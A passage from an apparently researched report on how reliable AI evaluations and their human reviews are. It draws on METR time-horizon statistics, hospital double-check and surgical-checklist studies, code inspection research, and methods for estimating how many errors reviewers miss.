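Barry demonstrates another weakness of the formula. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the logistic curve tends to become shallower to fit those failures. When Barry changed all of the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. This is not a programming error, so a second program implementing the same formula would give the same result.

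The table compares the penalty with the other sources of error that Barry examined. The sizes are for the 50% horizons of recent models.

| Source of error | Possible effect | Would a second program reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the slope | Up to 20% lower after correction | Yes, if its author worked from the printed formula |
| Shape of the curve | Up to 35% lower with reasonable alternatives | No |
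| Inaccurate human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0% to 60% | No, if both programs use the same times |
| Choice of tasks | Often a factor of two in either direction | No, if both programs use the same tasks |

The human times are a particular concern for long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the other 26. Barry found that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. Two programmers working from the same estimates will agree on the horizon even if many of the estimates are wrong. Finding those errors requires timing more people, which costs far more than writing another program.

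A correct calculation can also lead to a wrong conclusion. Some analysts, including Ord in 2026, inferred from the shape of METR's curves that an AI agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Zhao shows that the curves can't establish this. An agent's risk of failure could stay constant throughout each task, with half of the tasks being risky, averaging one failure per hour, and half safer, averaging one failure per ten hours. The agent would then complete 64% of one-hour tasks and 48% of two-hour tasks. That means 36% of attempts fail in the first hour, and 25% of the remaining attempts fail in the second. The risk seems to fall because most attempts at the risky tasks have already failed, leaving a larger share of attempts at the safer ones.

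Zhao analyzed repeated runs of the same tasks and found no sign that the risk declines within a task. It may even rise for some of the strongest models, although this result depends on assumptions that can't be verified with METR's data. Zhao suggests settling the question by testing agents on the same task at several lengths. Those results could not come from METR's code or an independent rewrite of it.

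## When does sign-off only record that a review took place?

A signature shows that someone approved an evaluation, but not whether that person would have noticed an error in it. Hospitals and software companies have used second checks for decades, and researchers have watched the checkers at work, planted errors for them to find and counted the errors they missed. Second checks vary widely in how many errors they catch, and the paperwork rarely shows whether a check was good.

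### Double checks of medicines

Many children's hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a child receives it. In 2016, observers followed 298 nurses at one such hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital required an independent double check for 3,563 of these doses. In this kind of check, the second nurse verifies the order, the calculation and the prepared medicine without hearing from the first nurse what to expect.

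Nurses carried out an independent check for only 36 of those doses (1%). Another 92.5% received what researchers call a primed check, in which the first nurse shared information, such as the name of the drug, before the second nurse checked the dose. The other 6.5% received an incomplete check or none. The hospital's policy explained independence step by step and included a flow chart, so vague instructions probably weren't the problem. An auditor who counted only second signatures would presumably have reported compliance above 90%.

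Errors were about as common with a double check (72 per 100 doses) as without one (71 per 100). The count included departures from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, whether or not they could harm a child. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check. The confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a modest benefit is possible. The result applies almost entirely to primed checks, because the 36 independent checks were too few to assess.

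For the other 1,577 doses, a double check was optional, and nurses did one for 416 of them. The double-checked doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for an optional check, perhaps because they were unsure of something, and a check requested out of doubt may be more useful than a compulsory one. But nurses were also less likely to be multitasking when they double-checked, so greater care in general could explain part of the difference, even though the researchers tried to adjust for such things.

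*Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, a randomised trial published in March 2026, compared the two in a simulation. In the trial, 82 nurses working in pairs gave medicines that contained planted errors, sometimes with single checks and sometimes with independent double checks. Single checks caught 66.3% of the errors and double checks caught 77.7%. Double checking added about five minutes for each set of medicines.

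That gain is about half of what two fully independent checkers should achieve. If each nurse misses 33.7% of the errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss 11.4%, so together they should find 88.6%. Some errors may have been hard for everyone, as some inputs were for Knight and Leveson's 27 programs. The trial also found signs of social loafing, in which people make less effort because they are working with others. Nurses with less than five years' experience found 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers, and double-checking did not significantly improve their results. For experienced nurses, double-checking raised the share of errors found from 63.2% to 82.5%, close to the 86.5% expected if their misses were unrelated.

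In an earlier simulation, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) also found a benefit, although most pairs missed the planted errors. Seven of the 21 pairs told to double-check found them, compared with two of the 22 pairs told to use single checks. In some cases the second nurse wrongly reassured a colleague who had raised a concern.

The benefits of double-checking medication are harder to find on a busy ward than in simulations, where researchers are watching. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies, found too little evidence to favour double checks over single ones. Only one of the three good-quality studies linked double checks to fewer errors, and none of the 13 measured whether double checks reduced harm to patients.

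### Surgical checklists in Ontario

Operating theatres provide a larger test of compulsory checks. In a 2009 international study, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after hospitals adopted the World Health Organization's surgical checklist. The surgical team pauses three times, before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before leaving the room, to confirm 19 items such as the patient's identity. Governments quickly promoted the checklist, and in 2010 Ontario began publishing how often each hospital used it.

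*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations from April to June 2010, and in at least 98% after that.

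Atul Gawande, a surgeon who helped develop the checklist, objected that the study was too small and measured the results too soon. The study's confidence interval runs from 20% lower odds of death to 3% higher, so it rules out anything like the halving reported in 2009. But it doesn't rule out the 18% reduction that Gawande, in *When checklists work and when they don't*, cites from US veterans' hospitals, where staff had a day of team training. If the drop in Ontario was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 later operations.

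Timing is a weaker objection to the Ontario study, which measured results in the fourth to sixth months after adoption. Deaths in the veterans' hospitals began to fall after three months, according to Gawande, and Urbach and colleagues got similar results when they tried longer periods. However, the benefit in the veterans' hospitals kept growing for a year, so a short study could still have missed most of it.

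Gawande's main complaint was that nobody had checked whether surgical teams used the checklist. He compared this to a drug trial in which nobody knows whether the patients took the drug. UK hospitals had also reported almost universal adoption, but observers found that teams followed the critical steps in only 9% of cases. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) describes a similar gap between hospital audits and what observers see. In another observational study, teams held nearly all the required pauses but properly verified every item in only 13% of the pauses before surgery and 3% of those at the end.

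Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) replied to their critics in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, arguing that the early studies had probably exaggerated the benefit of checklists. Teams tend to skip checklists in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die, so operations with a completed checklist look safer than they would otherwise. At one Dutch hospital, the odds of death fell only for patients whose teams had completed the whole checklist, and Urbach and colleagues attributed much of that pattern to this bias. Similarly, if an AI team signs off its routine evaluations but runs urgent ones without sign-off, the signed-off evaluations will probably contain fewer errors even if the reviewers never find any.

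Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher, blames weak implementation in AHRQ PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015). He thinks the checklist is really meant to make everyone in the room feel responsible for safety, which takes training and a surgeon who listens. Urbach and colleagues accept that checklists may improve teamwork, but say any such improvement didn't measurably change the outcomes they studied. The published compliance rate couldn't help resolve the disagreement, because a hospital could report 99% whether its teams carried out the checks or only ticked the boxes.

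### Inspections and code reviews

The best-known evidence for software review comes from IBM. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a formal procedure in which a small team goes through a program together. One member paraphrases the work aloud and covers every branch of the logic, while the others look for errors. A trained moderator, usually from an unrelated project, runs the meeting and writes a report within a day.

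In one business program of 4,439 statements, inspections of the design and code found 38 errors per thousand statements. Later testing found another eight per thousand, and six months of use revealed none, so the inspections caught 82% of the known errors. This figure is probably too high, because it leaves out errors that were never found. It also comes from one program written by two programmers. For systems software, Fagan reports that inspections found about two-thirds of the errors reported during development.

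These inspections were slow. For systems software, Fagan recommended that each person prepare at about 125 lines of code an hour, and that the team then cover about 150 lines an hour in the meeting. He limited sessions to two hours because teams found fewer errors after that. At 150 lines an hour, a team would need 20 hours of meetings to inspect a 3,000-line evaluation harness. Inspectors of the business program covered 539 statements an hour, which would cut the time to about five and a half hours. Fagan didn't test whether slower reading catches more errors, so his rates aren't a minimum standard. Still, a reviewer who approves 3,000 lines in ten minutes can't have done a comparable inspection.

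According to Communications of the ACM, several later studies found that inspectors didn't need to meet, or probably didn't, and a 1997 literature survey found that meetings delayed projects by an average of two weeks. Most companies now use a lighter process in which the author posts a change in a reviewing tool, and colleagues comment on it and approve it when they have time.

In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), Bacchelli and Bird studied code review at Microsoft. Of the 873 programmers they surveyed, 44% gave finding defects as their top reason for reviewing code. But only 14% of the 570 review comments they classified were about defects, and most of those concerned small logical errors. Another 29% suggested improvements such as clearer or shorter code. One senior developer reported often seeing reviewers comment on formatting while missing security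 problems.

The 14% doesn't show what share of defects the reviewers caught, because nobody knows how many they missed. If the code had few defects, even good reviewers would have had few to report. The comments do show how reviewers spend their effort, and Bacchelli and Bird's interviews suggest why. The hardest part of a review is understanding what the change does and why the author made it. In the survey, programmers said that finding defects required more understanding than any other goal of review. Reviewers who lack that understanding can still comment on simpler things, such as a variable's name.

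At Microsoft, a reviewer who didn't understand the code could ask its author, and some reviewers talked to the author in person in 20% to 40% of reviews. Asking may be less helpful when an AI agent wrote the evaluation and the person who submitted it hasn't studied every line. The reviewer would then have to work out what the code is for from the prompt and documentation. The Microsoft study covered code written by people, so it doesn't measure how many more errors reviewers would miss in this situation.

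### Why reviewers approve work they haven't really checked

The evidence against primed checks is less clear than the usual advice suggests. The concern is that a reviewer who sees the author's answer first may look for reasons to agree with it. In a chemotherapy simulation with ten nurses, researchers rearranged a checklist so that the second nurse would copy the pump's settings before looking at the prescription. The nurses caught no more pump errors than before. The researchers suspected that the change had only moved the problem to a later step, since nurses could still see what they expected to see when they compared their copied settings with the prescription.

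In AI evaluation, the ELT-Bench audit may show the same effect. The engineer who only read the model's reports never corrected the model, while those who wrote their own queries often disagreed with it. But they were judging different things, so this difference doesn't measure how much the reports influenced the reader.

There is clearer evidence that reviewers rely on other checkers. The 2026 nursing trial measured this directly, at least among less experienced nurses. One example from AI evaluation is Brand and Denain's confidence in the earlier reviews of SWE-bench Verified. Irregular's customers may also have failed to test its sandboxes because each trusted Irregular or one another, but this is only an inference.

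Time pressure affects whether people check at all. In the Sydney hospital, nurses were more likely to do the required double checks at weekends, when wards may be less busy. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses skip the procedure, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. Fagan warned in 1976 that managers would postpone inspections when a deadline approached. Irregular's testers also had short deadlines, but longer ones might not have led anyone to find the open connection.

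People also have less reason to search for faults if they can't stop the work. Fagan's moderator could hold code back until its author had resolved every known error, and if the author had reworked more than 5% of the material, the team had to inspect it all again. In a hospital, a nurse may defer to a more senior colleague rather than object. The published accounts of the 2026 cyber incidents don't describe a reviewer who objected and was overruled, so in AI evaluation this explanation remains an inference. Reviewers who can stop the work may still judge poorly. Anthropic's reviewers could keep faulty training environments out of use but wrongly dismissed some of the warnings.

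### Planting errors to test the reviewers

A team can't tell how good its reviews are by counting approvals. A long run of approvals without an objection could mean that the authors are excellent or that the reviewers aren't checking the work. If 5% of evaluations have a serious fault and reviewers catch half of these, the chance that 200 reviews in a row would find nothing is less than 1%. A team with such a record should find out which explanation is right.

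The most direct way to test a review is to plant known errors and count how many the reviewers find. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff handled a simulated prescription with hidden hazards. They identified or avoided a median of six of the eight hazards, but performed a median of only one of the seven steps in a proper double check. Scoring only the hazards would not have shown how few of the steps staff performed.

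An evaluation team can test its reviews by having someone who isn't reviewing copy an evaluation and add, say, 20 errors. That person might swap two entries in the answer key, make the scorer accept an empty file, change the token limit or delete a necessary detail from the prompt. Errors the team has made before are especially useful, because someone has already missed them. The person keeps a list of the changes and runs the copy only in a sandbox with no outside connection. Afterwards, the team deletes the copy and checks that the version in use still matches the original commit, to make sure no test errors got into it.

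If the reviewers find 12 of the 20 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 60%. If they also find nine genuine errors, and catch genuine errors at the same rate as planted ones, the evaluation originally contained about 9 / 0.6 = 15 genuine errors, so about six remain. With only 20 planted errors, however, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%, which would leave between about 3 and 14 genuine errors.

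Planted errors may also be easier to find than real ones, because people can plant only mistakes they have thought of. Scoring each kind of error separately helps to expose this problem. In the chemotherapy simulation, nurses caught 15% of patient-identity errors with the original checklist and 80% after researchers added a specific instruction to compare the patient's armband with the drug label. The new checklist also told nurses to stop and consider whether the order made sense, but they still caught none of the errors that required clinical judgement, such as an inappropriate order. A "fit for purpose" box on a sign-off form may do just as little to help reviewers catch specification errors.

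A team could use the same method to measure the effect of seeing the answer first. It would randomly assign reviewers either to receive the reference solution at the start or to work out their own answer before seeing it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 50% and 70%, it would need about 90 planted errors in each group, or more if each reviewer checks many of them. That is too many for most small teams, but several organisations could pool their results.

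### Estimating how many errors two reviewers missed

A team can also estimate the number of missed errors without planting any, as long as two people review the same evaluation separately. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer has found half of the first reviewer's 12 errors. If that reviewer finds half of all errors, then 10 must be half the total:

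estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Between them, the reviewers have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors, so an estimated four remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping, with the animals caught both times as the overlap.

The estimate depends heavily on the size of the overlap:

| Errors on both lists | Different errors found | Estimated total | Estimated number missed |
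|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 30 | 12 |
| 5 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| 6 | 16 | 20 | 4 |
| 7 | 15 | 17 | 2 |
| 8 | 14 | 15 | 1 |

One more or one fewer shared error changes the estimate considerably, so the team needs a firm rule for when two findings count as the same, such as BenchGuard's test of whether one repair would fix both. The team should also remove false alarms first. If the lists don't overlap, as was typical in the Lucent inspections, the formula divides by zero and gives no estimate.

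Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. If the evaluation contains another 10 errors that neither reviewer could recognise, the two lists stay the same. The formula still gives a total of 20 errors when there are actually 30, and 14 remain instead of four.

The same problem arises if some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose there are 10 easy errors, which each reviewer finds 90% of the time, and 10 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds 10 errors, and about eight are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 12. Together the reviewers have found nearly 12, so they would conclude that almost none are left, when about eight are. A large overlap is therefore weak evidence of a thorough review, because it may only mean that both reviewers found the obvious errors.

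In the BIXBench audit, if the five possible new faults are genuine, the experts found 24 problems and the AI models found 25, with 20 in common. The formula gives an estimated total of 24 × 25 / 20 = 30, only one more than the 29 already known. This estimate is best treated as a minimum, because people and models may miss the same errors. Both are more likely to notice a missing instruction than a subtle scientific mistake. If the estimate suggests that many errors remain, the team should keep looking, but a low estimate isn't a good reason to stop.

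Reviewers can also bias the estimate upwards by dividing the work. If one concentrates on the scorer and the other on the answer key, their lists will hardly overlap, even if each has found nearly everything in their own part. The estimate therefore requires both people to review the same material, at least for a sample of tasks.

### Why keep records of weak reviews?

A record can be useful even if the review caught nothing. When an evaluation turns out to be faulty, the organisation has to work out which results the fault affects. With a reliable record of each test's network access, Anthropic could have found the January incident in its first search, even if the original reviewer had missed the problem.

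Records also make it possible to hold someone accountable. After an accident, an investigator can see who approved the test and what evidence that person had. This works best if one person clearly has final responsibility. Studies of double checks in nursing suggest that when two people check, neither may take full responsibility, and adding more signatures could make this worse.

Authors may take more care if they know a named colleague will read their work. One Microsoft manager told Bacchelli and Bird that having to explain code to peers raised its standard, and that this process mattered even more than the result. Fagan reported that programmers usually improved after seeing which errors inspectors had found in their earlier work. He advised managers never to use those findings in performance appraisals, presumably because this would give people a reason to hide errors.

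But in the 2026 nursing trial, less experienced nurses did worse as first checkers when a second check was still to come. An author who expects a reviewer to catch mistakes might become careless in the same way. To discourage this, a team can ask the author to run and record a full set of checks before the reviewer sees the evaluation. Any error the reviewer then finds is one the author's checks missed, so the team can compare the two records over time to see how much the reviewer adds.
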